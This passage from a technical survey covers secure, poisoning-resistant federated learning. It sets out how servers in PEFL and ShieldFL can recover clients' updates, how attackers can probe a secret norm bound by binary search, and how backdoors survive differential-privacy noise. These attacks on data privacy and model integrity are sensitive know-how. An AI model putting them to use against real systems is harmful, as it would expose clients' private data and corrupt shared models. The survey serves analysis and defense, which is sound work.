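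Even without colluders, BREA's server knows one point, the average of the selected updates, and it can use the pairwise distances to calculate each client's distance from this average. A single colluder then provides the second point and the first equation. The BREA paper states that the server learns the distances. Its privacy claim covers attacks by the server alone or by up to $T$ clients that share information with one another, but not attacks in which clients share their updates with the server.

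He et al. call the leak "marginal" for high-dimensional networks, arguing that a distance doesn't show whether two updates differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one. This is true of a single distance, but a server that knows several updates can distinguish the two cases using another update's distances to them. The argument therefore depends on the server not colluding with clients, who could share their updates with it. The paper is inconsistent about this, first allowing such collusion and then assuming that servers have no incentive for it.

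If the second server in their protocol knows none of the updates, it learns only how similar the clients' updates are to each other. Even that could matter if the clients are hospitals and similar updates indicate similar patients.

### Masks that hid too little

The designers of Krum protocols knew that they were revealing distances. In other systems, cryptanalysts found leaks that the designers had missed.

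PEFL, published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, uses two servers that don't collude. Clients send the first server encrypted updates that only the second can decrypt, and the first masks the encrypted values before passing them on. The servers give each update a weight that depends on its correlation with the coordinate-wise median. *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (Schneider, Suresh and Yalame, 2024) shows that the second server can recover every client's update in full.

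The first server uses a different kind of mask in each step.

| Step | The second server sees | The mask is the same for |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Each entry plus $r$ | All clients, for a given parameter |
| Correlation | Each entry times $p$ | All parameters, for a given client |
| Weighted sum | Each entry plus $s$ | All parameters, for a given client |

Suppose a client's update is (3, 4), with $p = 5$ and $s = 20$. The second server sees (15, 20) in the correlation step and (23, 24) in the last step. Subtracting the two entries of (23, 24) removes $s$ and shows that the true entries differ by 1. The entries of (15, 20) differ by 5, so $p$ must be 5. Dividing 15 and 20 by 5 gives the update. The server can repeat this for every client.

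In an even simpler attack, the second server registers as a client and submits an honest update, which doesn't violate the protocol. Because it knows its own entries, it can calculate $r$ for each parameter from the median step and subtract it from everyone else's values. A single known entry is enough, because it gives $r$ for one parameter and so reveals that entry in every client's update. Each client's entry then gives that client's $p$, which reveals the rest of the update.

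Using a fresh mask for every value would break PEFL. The servers can find the median of masked values only if they shift all clients' values by the same amount, and they can compute the correlation correctly only if they multiply all of a client's entries by the same number. Schneider and colleagues therefore conclude that no immediate fix makes the system private.

Schneider and colleagues first published the attack in January 2023, but several later papers repeated PEFL's errors or adopted its constructions. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations on Google Scholar. They reposted their comment that year to make it easier to find.

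### ShieldFL and its repair

Wu and colleagues found a similar flaw in ShieldFL, which also uses two servers. Clients scale their updates to length 1, and the servers compare each update with the combined update from the previous round. The first server adds the same random vector to both before the second server decrypts them.

Ignoring the scaling, suppose that the client's update is (3, 4), the previous combined update is (1, 2) and the random vector is (50, 70). The second server sees (53, 74) and (51, 72), and subtracting them removes the random vector and leaves (2, 2). The server can do this for every client, so it can also calculate the difference between any two clients' updates. If it registers as a client itself, it knows one update and can use these differences to calculate all the others.

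Wu and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need a known update. Every update has length 1, which gives the server one equation for each of the $n$ clients. Subtracting one of these equations from another gives a linear equation, as with distances. The method has enough equations for models with up to $n + 1$ parameters. Wu and colleagues put the limit at $2n + 1$, but $n$ of the equations they count repeat others. Real models have far more parameters than there are clients, so registering as a client is the greater danger.

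As in PEFL, separate masks would make the comparison wrong, so Wu and colleagues switched to encryption that supports multiplication. The first server multiplies the encrypted entries and masks only the products. The second server decrypts and adds up the masked products, and the first server subtracts the masks from the total to get the cosine. This also reduces the exchanges between the servers from four rounds to two.

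In the repaired scheme, the first server still learns each update's squared length and two cosines. The length is harmless because it is 1 for every honest client. The first cosine compares the update with the previous combined update. If the first server registers as a client, as the second server could in ShieldFL, it receives the combined update and learns how closely each client's update aligns with it.

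A colluding client can add a direction of its choice to the comparisons. The scheme treats the update least similar to the previous combined update as poisoned, and the second cosine compares every other update with it. The colluder can make its own update the least similar by sending almost the opposite of the previous combined update, plus a small component in the direction it wants to test.

Wu and colleagues support their repair with a security proof that treats the cosines as permitted output. The security definition used in the proof also lists the clients' gradients among the simulator's inputs. A simulator that has the gradients could fake any message, so the definition as written doesn't guarantee privacy. However, the steps of the proof replace the gradients with random values, so this may be a notation error.

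LSFL, the system that DSFL was meant to fix, also leaked updates because it compared every client with the same reference. In *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report flaws in both NSPFL's private training and its audits of data integrity. They propose countermeasures that they consider useful for private multiparty computation in general.

### Revealing only totals

Hou and colleagues asked how little a server can learn and still apply a robust rule. They call their standard aggregated privacy. The designer of a rule picks a function $\varphi$, and a protocol meets the standard if the server and any colluding clients learn only

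$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(u_i)$$

If $\varphi(u) = u$, this is ordinary secure aggregation. Hou and colleagues write that no earlier robust protocol meets the standard. BREA and ByzSecAgg fail because they reveal distances, and EIFFeL and RoFL because they reveal whether each update is valid.

One version of their own protocol, PriRoAgg, uses $\varphi(u) = (\text{sign}(u), u)$, where the sign is 1 for a positive entry and 0 for a negative one. For every parameter, the server learns the sum and the number of clients with a positive entry. If too few clients agree on the sign, the server reverses that entry of the sum, which is meant to stop a minority from planting a backdoor. (The threshold printed in the paper is one more than the number of malicious clients. One of the two signs always has at least half of the clients, so when malicious clients are a clear minority this threshold would never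 reverse anything. It is probably a mistake.)

Totals can still reveal facts about individual clients. Suppose three clients submit the updates 4, 7 and 5. The server learns that the sum is 16 and that three updates are positive, so it knows that every client's update is positive.

How strict the standard is also depends on $\varphi$. If $\varphi(u) = (u, u^2)$ and two clients send updates of 4 and 7, the totals are 11 and 65. No other pair of numbers has these totals, so the server can work out both updates, though not which client sent which. With more clients, adding higher powers of $u$ to $\varphi$ has the same effect.

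PriRoAgg also discloses which clients' proofs failed. Honest clients always pass its checks, but they can also always pass those in EIFFeL and RoFL by clipping their updates. It is therefore unclear why revealing which clients passed violates the standard in those systems but not in PriRoAgg.

PriRoAgg's commitments can also leak information about clients. Like BREA's, they lack a random factor, so anyone can check a guess at the committed values. Each commitment covers a whole piece of the update instead of a single entry, which makes guessing infeasible when the piece holds thousands of ordinary entries. But a piece that contains only zeros always has the commitment 1, which would show that the client's data didn't affect those parameters.

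Proving that clients computed $\varphi$ correctly takes a lot of communication. Each client creates a Prio-style proof and sends a share of it to every other client. If the calculation has $P$ multiplications, each share has about $2P$ numbers. With a million parameters and only one multiplication per parameter, a client in a cohort of 100 would send about 200 million numbers. The calculation repeats the same pattern for every parameter, and Hou and colleagues use this to reduce the work.

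The standard also limits the choice of aggregation rule. Besides the sign-based rule, PriRoAgg can run RFA, an approximate geometric median, because RFA needs only sums. Krum needs the distances between individual clients' updates, so the server couldn't run it from sums unless they revealed those distances.

### Feedback for attackers

Disclosing who failed a check also helps attackers. Suppose a server keeps its norm bound secret but tells clients whether their updates passed. An attacker that knows the bound lies between 0 and 16 can try an update of length 8, then 4 if it fails or 12 if it passes, and keep halving the range. After ten tries, the attacker knows the bound to within 1/64. An attacker that controls several clients can try several lengths per round. It can probe a similarity check in the same way, by gradually mixing more of a harmful direction into an ordinary update.

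In Lesaignoux and colleagues' system, the server excludes updates whose cosine similarity with the sum of all updates is below a threshold. Only the server sees these decisions, and its public proofs reveal neither which clients it excluded nor how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that this secrecy makes it harder for attackers to craft updates that narrowly pass the check.

Even when the checks' decisions are hidden, an attacker can test the new model that clients receive to see whether its backdoor has become stronger. This feedback is slower and less reliable than seeing the decisions, since one update has little effect on the average and other clients change the model too.

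Norm bounds have an advantage here because they don't need to be secret. Lycklama and colleagues assume that attackers know the bound, and it still limits them. Secrecy matters more for rules that check an update's direction, because attackers have more ways to adapt to them.

If even the servers don't learn which clients failed, as in AlphaFL, they can't use the checks to ban cheaters. If only the server learns this, it can ban repeat offenders, but the attacker can infer from each ban that its last updates were too extreme to pass.

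### What remains in the sum

Even if a check reveals nothing, the server still learns the sum of the updates, which can leak information about a single client among many. Suppose the server suspects that a client sent a particular update $v$ of length 1, perhaps because it can reproduce the client's training on a known photo. It can test this by computing the inner product of $v$ and the sum.

As an idealized case, take 100 clients and a million parameters, and let the other updates have length 1 and point in independent random directions. If the client sent $v$, the result is about 1. If it sent an unrelated update, the result is about 0. The other 99 updates add a random error with a standard deviation of only about

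$$\sqrt{\frac{99}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.01$$

so the server can easily tell the two cases apart. Real updates have directions in common because all clients train the same model, and a server can rarely reproduce a client's update exactly. The real test is therefore less reliable, but masking the individual updates does nothing to prevent it.

Comparing rounds can reveal more. If A, B and C take part in one round and the sum is 16, and only B and C take part in the next and the sum is 12, A's update was probably about 4. This works only if B's and C's updates barely change between the rounds.

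A malicious server can also manipulate the model so that the sum reveals more. Hou and colleagues point out that EIFFeL and RoFL are vulnerable to recent attacks in which the server actively extracts data, and they conclude that both systems really protect clients only from a semi-honest server. This doesn't contradict EIFFeL's proof, which limits what the server can learn beyond the sum but not what the sum contains. Limiting what the sum reveals requires changing the sum, for example by adding random noise.

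## Theorems on combining differential privacy with poisoning resistance

Noise in the sum limits what the server can infer about a client. It sometimes limits poisoning too, because differential privacy guarantees that no single client, malicious or honest, changes the distribution of trained models by much. But noise can also hide an attacker among honest clients. Who adds the noise largely determines which effect is stronger.

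### The group-privacy bound

Leaving $\delta$ aside for now, changing one client's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ attackers, we can change the clients one at a time. Let $D_0$ be the data without an attack and $D_k$ the data after all $k$ changes. Each step adds at most another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

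The set $S$ can contain any models, such as all those that label cars with racing stripes as birds. Suppose training would produce such a model 1 percent of the time without an attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten attackers can raise this to at most 2.7 percent, because $e^{10 \times 0.1} \approx 2.7$. The bound covers every attack, including the backdoors on rare inputs that norm bounds failed to stop in experiments.

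With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor for a single attacker is $e^{8}$, or about 2,981. Multiplying 1 percent by this factor gives more than 100 percent, so the bound rules out nothing. In general, the bound is uninformative once the number of attackers $k$ reaches $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the probability without an attack. When $p$ is 1 percent, this happens with 47 attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five at $\varepsilon = 1$ and one at $\varepsilon = 8$.

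Here $k$ counts all the attackers who take part during training, not just those in one cohort. If 0.1 percent of a million clients are malicious, there are 1,000 attackers, and the bound limits an outcome with $p$ = 1 percent only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005.

Rare inputs also tend to have a high $p$. A model trained on very few photos of Southwest planes might classify them as trucks 20 percent of the time without any attack, and ten attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could raise this to 54 percent. The operator can't fix this by relying on the few honest clients who have such photos, because the same bound limits their influence.

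Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a defense against poisoning. They assume a trusted party that trains on everyone's data and adds the noise. The attacker knows all the data and the training method, but not the random noise, and can change up to $k$ records. It wants to minimize a cost $J$, such as the expected squared distance between the trained model and a model of its choice. If the cost can't be negative, then

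$$J(D_k) \;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D_0)$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker has to change at least 24 records to reduce the value of the objective it minimizes to a tenth. Ma, Zhu and Hsu's attacks did less damage than this bound allows.

Their theorem limits the effect of changing a given number of records, but a malicious client controls all of its own records. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a single record, a client that falsifies 600 records can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{60}$. A client that writes its update directly isn't even limited to updates that false records could produce. Federated learning therefore needs a guarantee for whole clients, and this guarantee holds against attackers only if someone enforces the clipping bound used to set the noise level.

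### What delta adds

Most federated systems add normally distributed (Gaussian) noise, for which the privacy guarantee needs a nonzero $\delta$. Each change of one client then adds $\delta$ to the bound, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added:

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the extra term is 0.00016 for ten attackers, but it exceeds 1 for 93 attackers. The bound is then vacuous, even for an outcome that would never occur without an attack.

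Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived the corresponding limit for costs between 0 and a maximum $\bar C$:

$$J(D_k) \;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}\bigl(J(D_0) + c\bigr) - c, \qquad c = \frac{\bar C\,\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

When $\delta = 0$, the attacker can never reduce a positive cost to zero, but the theorem does not rule this out for $\delta > 0$ and large enough $k$.

### Noise that makes honest clients look like outliers

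Clients that don't trust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them, which is called local differential privacy. The server can still inspect individual updates, but only with the noise included.

Suppose honest clients all compute the same update of length 1, with a million entries, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. This is far too little noise to protect a whole client well, but the noise vector still has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$, so two honest messages are about 14.1 apart. An attacker who sends the exact opposite of the honest update, without noise, is about 10.2 from every honest message. Krum would choose the attacker's update because it is closer to the honest messages than they are to one another.

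Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analyzed this conflict for a semi-honest, or curious, server. Each client averages the gradients of $b$ records and adds noise to protect any one record in that training step. If gradients have length at most $G_{\max}$, each entry needs noise with standard deviation

$$s = \frac{2G_{\max}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

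The known proofs for Krum, the median and similar rules require honest gradients to be close together relative to the length of the true gradient $g$. With noise, this condition becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d s^2}}{\lVert g \rVert} \;\le\; k_F(n, f)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the honest gradients before noise and $k_F$ depends on the rule, the number of clients $n$ and the number of attackers $f$. The noise term grows with the number of parameters $d$, while the right side doesn't change.

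Among the rules they considered, the most tolerant was minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that lie closest together. It can meet the condition only if

$$\frac{f}{n} \;\le\; \frac{cb}{8\sqrt{d} + cb}, \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}$$

Guerraoui and colleagues apply this to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, and conclude that it needs batches of more than 5,000 records. That figure leaves out the constants. With $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a batch of 5,000 tolerates about 3 percent malicious clients, and a batch of 128 tolerates fewer than one in a thousand. Tolerating 10 percent takes a batch of about 17,000 records, which few clients have.

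For strongly convex problems, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, they also found that the error after $T$ steps can grow as $d\ln(1/\delta)/(Tb^2\varepsilon^2)$. Without noise, the error doesn't depend on $d$. However, the proof that the error can be this large uses a hypothetical rule that outputs one honest client's gradient in each step. This rule never averages the noise away, so the result doesn't show that every robust rule must have an error this large.

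The condition on the variance has a similar weakness. It is sufficient for the robustness proofs but not necessary, so a rule that violates it may still work. Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their test with a 69-parameter model, noise and robustness worked together once the batches were large enough.

### The unavoidable cost of having both

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, looked for a limit that applies to every algorithm. They keep the curious server and the protection of single records, but $\varepsilon$ now covers the whole training run. With $m$ records per client, any algorithm that is both private and robust has an error, in the worst case, of at least about

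$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

The formula omits constants and logarithms. The error is the extra loss on honest clients' data compared with the best possible model. The first term comes from privacy alone and the third from attackers alone. More training can't remove the third term, in which $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The middle term is the additional error from requiring privacy when attackers are present. Allouah and colleagues derive it by constructing datasets for which an accurate, robust algorithm would reveal the average of one client's data, which privacy forbids.

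The middle term is $f/d$ times the first. With ten attackers and a million parameters, combining privacy with poisoning resistance adds an error only a hundred-thousandth as large as the error from privacy alone. This is much more encouraging than the 2021 result, and Allouah and colleagues attribute the difference to the restrictive condition in the earlier analysis.

To reach this limit, the server needs a rule that exploits the fact that noise spreads over all directions, even though its total is large because each update has many entries. In 500 updates with 250,000 entries each, the total variance of the noise is 250,000 times that of one entry, but the variance along the direction where it varies most is only about 550 times that of one entry. Malicious clients who all push the same way add variance along one direction. Under the proposed rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging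 (SMEA), the server compares every group of $n-f$ updates by the variance along the direction where the group varies most, and averages the group for which this variance is smallest.

SMEA is practical only for the smallest cohorts. With 100 clients and ten attackers, it would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. For the median and similar rules, the known guarantees have an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, which brings back the dependence on model size.

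The theorem's proof of the lower limit also assumes a very small $\varepsilon$, at most about 0.007 for 100 clients with 600 records each, although a looser version avoids this restriction. Allouah and colleagues' proof that SMEA reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, covers only strongly convex problems and some related ones, not deep networks in general.

### Noise that partly cancels

If 100 clients each add enough local noise to protect themselves, the noise in the sum has 100 times the variance of one client's noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, reduced this variance with an algorithm called CafCor, which uses canceling masks like those in secure aggregation.

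In CafCor, pairs of clients use shared seeds to generate Gaussian noise that cancels between them, and each client also adds some noise of its own. Unlike the masks in secure aggregation, this noise is limited in size, so the server can still compare individual messages and run a robust aggregation rule. The server is semi-honest but may collude with malicious clients, who can reveal the seeds they share with others. CafCor protects each client's whole dataset.

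Let $N$ be the noise variance per entry that a client would need on its own. By Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan's privacy theorem, a CafCor message has noise variance of about $2N$ per entry if there are no attackers and both kinds of noise have equal variance. Each message is therefore noisier, but cancellation reduces the variance in a sum of 100 messages from $100N$ to about $2N$.

The benefit shrinks when there are attackers. If the server excludes ten malicious clients, the noise that the other 90 share with them no longer cancels. The variance of the sum is then about $22N$, compared with $90N$ for local noise. Clients that disconnect also leave noise that doesn't cancel.

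This is why the error from privacy in CafCor is proportional to $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. It would be $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ with a trusted server and no attackers, and $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ with local noise. If attackers make up a fixed share of the clients, CafCor improves on local noise only by a constant factor.

CafCor also replaces SMEA with a practical filter. The server gives every update a weight of 1 and finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It then lowers each update's weight according to how far the update deviates in that direction, reducing the most extreme update's weight to 0. The server repeats this at most $2f$ times and keeps the weighted average whose weights give the smallest variance in the direction of greatest variation. A fast version takes time roughly proportional to $fnd$.

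In the main experiments, with 100 clients and about 431,000 parameters, $\varepsilon$ was between 26 and 40. At those values the group-privacy bound is vacuous even for a single attacker, so any robustness comes from the filter.

### A server that everyone trusts

If clients trust the server with their updates, the server can apply a robust rule to the plain updates and add noise only to the result. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work in which privacy and robustness even help each other under this assumption.

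Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, derived the cost for federated learning when the noise protects whole clients. They measure error by the squared length of the remaining gradient, which is zero at the best model. Ignoring constants, the worst case for any algorithm is at least

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 \;+\; \left(1 + \frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

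If 250 of 1,000 clients are malicious, the second term is about 2.2 times what it would be without attackers. The number of records per client doesn't appear, because in the worst case each client has many copies of the same record.

The ByzULDP algorithm uses the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The amount of noise the server must add for privacy depends on how far one honest client can move the result. To reduce that influence, the server first mixes every client's message with the noisy result of the previous round. If the message makes up a tenth of the mixture, the client has a tenth of the influence, and the server can add a tenth of the noise. Without this step, the error bound for non-convex problems, such as training neural networks, grows without limit as training continues.

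For strongly convex problems, ByzULDP matches the lower bound up to problem-dependent constants when clients' gradients differ about as much as clipping allows. A gap to the lower bound remains for non-convex problems.

| Result | Server | Who adds noise | Protects | Error from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Curious | Each client | One record, per step | $d/(Tb^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
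| Allouah and colleagues (2023) | Curious | Each client | One record | $(d+f)/(nm^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| CafCor | Curious, may collude with attackers | Clients, partly canceling | A whole client | $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| ByzULDP | Trusted | The server | A whole client | $(1+f/n)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

In the last two rows, the factor in front of $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ is much larger without a trusted server. With 1,000 clients and 250 attackers, it is 251 for CafCor, which doesn't require a trusted server, and 1.25 for ByzULDP, which does. Xiang and colleagues present the ByzULDP result as an improved bound, but much of the improvement comes from assuming that the server is trusted.

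### Client noise and norm checks

None of the four results in the table uses secure aggregation, so the server sees each client's update, with or without noise. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each client can add part of the noise. Suppose the sum needs noise with standard deviation $zC$ in each entry, where $C$ is the clipping bound and $z$ is the noise multiplier. The variances of independent noise add, so each of the $n$ clients can add noise with standard deviation $zC/\sqrt{n}$.

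That is little noise per entry, but over $d$ entries the noise vector has a length of about

$$\frac{zC}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \sqrt{d} \;=\; zC\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 250,000 parameters, 500 clients and $z = 1$, each client's noise has length about $22C$. If clients add noise before the norm check, the check has to accept vectors of that length to avoid rejecting every honest client. A malicious client can then leave out the noise and send a crafted update of length $22C$, although the operator meant to limit updates to length $C$.

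| Parameters | Noise length, 500 clients | Noise length, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 22C | 5C |
| 1,000,000 | 45C | 10C |
| 25,000,000 | 224C | 50C |

The noise in the sum doesn't make up for this. When $z = 1$, its standard deviation in any one direction is only $C$, so an attacker limited to $C$ can shift the sum by one standard deviation, while an attacker with $22C$ can shift it by 22 standard deviations. The group-privacy bound treats the second attacker as about 22 clients. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that attacker can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 9, instead of 1.1.

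Malicious clients who leave out their noise also weaken everyone else's privacy. If the operator can count on only half of the 500 clients to add noise, the length of each honest client's noise has to rise from $22C$ to $32C$.

### Proving the clip separately

A client could commit to its clipped update and its noise separately. It would then prove that the update has length at most $C$ and that its masked message contains the sum of the update and the noise.

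But the attacker can now put its crafted vector into the noise. A norm bound on the noise doesn't prevent this, because it would have to allow honest noise, which has length $22C$. The client has to prove that it drew the noise at random. For example, it could commit to a secret seed, receive a random value from the server, and generate the noise from both. Because the client commits before it sees the server's value, it can't choose the noise, and the server can't subtract the noise without knowing the seed.

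Checking this would require the client to run the generator inside a zero-knowledge proof for every entry, which takes a lot of computation, as it does for masks. A 2023 design by Gu and others uses zero-knowledge proofs and secure aggregation against malicious clients and an untrusted server. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan object that these tools are computationally intensive and that Gu and others don't quantify the loss in accuracy.

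### Letting the servers add the noise

Checking the update before adding noise is simpler. A single server can add the noise to the sum it receives, but this protects clients only from people who see the finished model, not from the server. Code in a trusted execution environment could add the noise without the operator seeing it.

*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) divides the task between two semi-honest servers that don't collude. Each client clips each record's gradient to length $R$ and its whole update to length $C$, then splits the update into two shares. The servers use the shares to check the update's squared length, much as in ELSA, and learn only whether it is within the bound. Because the update has no noise yet, they can enforce $C$ itself instead of $22C$.

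Each server then adds up its shares of the valid updates, adds its own Gaussian noise and exchanges the result with the other server. A server can subtract its own noise from the total but not the other server's, so each server's noise must be enough on its own to protect the clients. The total noise has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation that a trusted server would need, compared with ten times if 100 clients each added noise locally.

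This protection holds no matter how many clients collude. It also holds against a server that secretly leaves out its own noise, because the other server's noise still protects clients from that server. In that case, however, the model that others see contains less noise than promised, and the defense against poisoning is also weaker. In the tests, a round of PRECAD took about seven times as long as a round with local noise.

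Gu and colleagues also use group privacy to limit how much $K$ malicious clients can change the model's loss on any input. Their theorem is weak at realistic settings because they choose the noise to protect single records. A malicious client can contribute up to $C$, so if $C$ is 20 times $R$, the noise would have to be 20 times larger to limit a client as strongly as it limits a record.

Even without this difference, the bound can fail to guarantee anything about the final model. In one of their settings, training runs for 5,000 rounds, each client takes part with probability 0.1, and each server's noise has a standard deviation of $R$. If $C$ equals $R$ and the expected loss without an attack is 1 percent of its maximum, then by their formula a single malicious client could raise the loss to its maximum. The norm check would still limit the norm of that client's update to $C$ in every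 round.

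## Experiments with clipping and noise as poisoning defenses

In one experiment, ten attackers tried to plant a backdoor in a model trained with $\varepsilon = 3$. The group-privacy bound allows ten attackers to multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, which is too loose to rule out a successful attack. Clipping and noise still cut the backdoor's success rate from 67 to 20 percent. Differential privacy can therefore protect a model even when the theorems give no useful guarantee, but other experiments found attacks that exploit the noise.

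None of the experiments in this section ran secure aggregation. The server received each client's update individually, with or without noise.

### Clipping and noise on the same tasks

The ten-attacker result comes from Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro's *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, which compares noise added by the server (central noise) with noise added by clients (local noise). Both methods include clipping. The local method protects only single records, while the central one protects whole clients, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives a weaker privacy guarantee with local noise.

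In the main test on handwritten digits, 24 of 2,400 clients took part in each round, and one of the 24 was malicious. The attacker wanted the model to classify any digit with a white pixel in the corner as a 0.

| Defense | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Norm bound of 5 and a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
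| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% (69% in another passage) |

The two rows with a bound of 5 differ only in noise, which more than halved the backdoor's success. In the same comparison on other data, noise helped less. It reduced the success rate from 26 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10 photos and from 43 to 35 percent on tweets. On Reddit comments, where the attacker planted three false sentence endings, the rate fell from 60–70 percent to 55–60 percent.

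Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of differential privacy stop backdoors better than a norm bound does. On the digits, their results clearly support this only for a bound of 5. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as central noise with $\varepsilon = 3$, and accuracy was 12 percentage points higher. An operator who wants only to stop this backdoor would do better to tighten the bound than to add enough noise for privacy.

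When the task was to label tweets as positive or negative, central noise with $\varepsilon = 2.2$ reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95 to 15 percent. However, accuracy fell from about 80 to 55 percent, and guessing would be right about half the time. On Reddit comments, central noise with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ lowered the accuracy of word prediction only from 19 to 16 percent, but the three backdoors still worked 39 to 50 percent of the time.

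The results for central noise should also hold under secure aggregation if the protocol enforces the clipping bound, because the server needs only the sum of the updates to add its noise.

### Certificates that cover a few clients

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to certify individual predictions. Their server adds central noise, so training on the same data gives a different model each time. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence of these models in the most likely answer and $F_B$ their average confidence in the runner-up. Leaving $\delta$ aside, $k$ malicious clients can shrink $F_A$ by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and raise $F_B$ by at most the same factor. With $\delta$ included, they can't change the answer if $k$ is smaller than

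$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

The certificate covers every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the models only had to tell 0 from 1, and 20 of 200 clients took part in each round. The certificates covered the most malicious clients, about four, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, where the model was still 97 percent accurate. (A later passage gives about five clients at $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$, which conflicts with this.)

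Four is also the most the formula allows at that $\varepsilon$, because Xie and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0029. Less confident predictions get weaker certificates.

| Confidence in the top answer and the runner-up | K | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | None |

Models tend to be less confident about rare inputs, so the certificates are likely to be weakest on those inputs, where norm bounds also worked poorly. Adding noise lowers $\varepsilon$ but also makes the model less confident, so more noise doesn't necessarily help. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15 for telling airplanes from birds and 0.22 for tweets. Certificates covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

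Protecting individual records gives a much weaker certificate than protecting whole clients. In a digit experiment with ten clients, the record-level certificate covered about 12 poisoned records. At a similar $\varepsilon$, the client-level certificate covered about five clients, who together held about 1,250 records.

Computing the certificates also weakens the privacy guarantee. To estimate the average confidences, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the same data. With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ for each, basic composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 630, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. Training fewer models lowers the total but makes the estimates less certain. On the airplane and bird photos, a certificate for four malicious clients required a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10 at a confidence level of 80 percent.

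Xie and colleagues also compared real attacks with the theoretical limit on how far attackers can reduce their own loss, meaning the model's error on the answers they want. The measured loss was close to the limit when there were few attackers, but there was a gap when there were many. Weak attacks may explain part of the gap, since stronger ones came closer to the limit. As the theorem predicts, a smaller $\varepsilon$ always made it harder for attackers to reduce their loss.

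Multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference in these tests. Clipping explains this even without the noise, because it undoes the scaling.

### Malicious clients who leave out the noise

When Naseri and colleagues let attackers leave out the local noise, the backdoor worked better than it had without any privacy protection. They suggest that clipping and noise restrict what honest clients can contribute and so give attackers more influence. The server didn't clip updates in these runs, so attackers who opted out avoided clipping as well as noise, and the experiment doesn't show how much of their advantage came from avoiding each.

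*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proved that some advantage for attackers is unavoidable. Its simplest example is a survey in which each person holds either +1 or −1. To protect their answers, people report the true value with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and the opposite value otherwise. The average report is then $\varepsilon$ times the true average, so the server divides it by $\varepsilon$.

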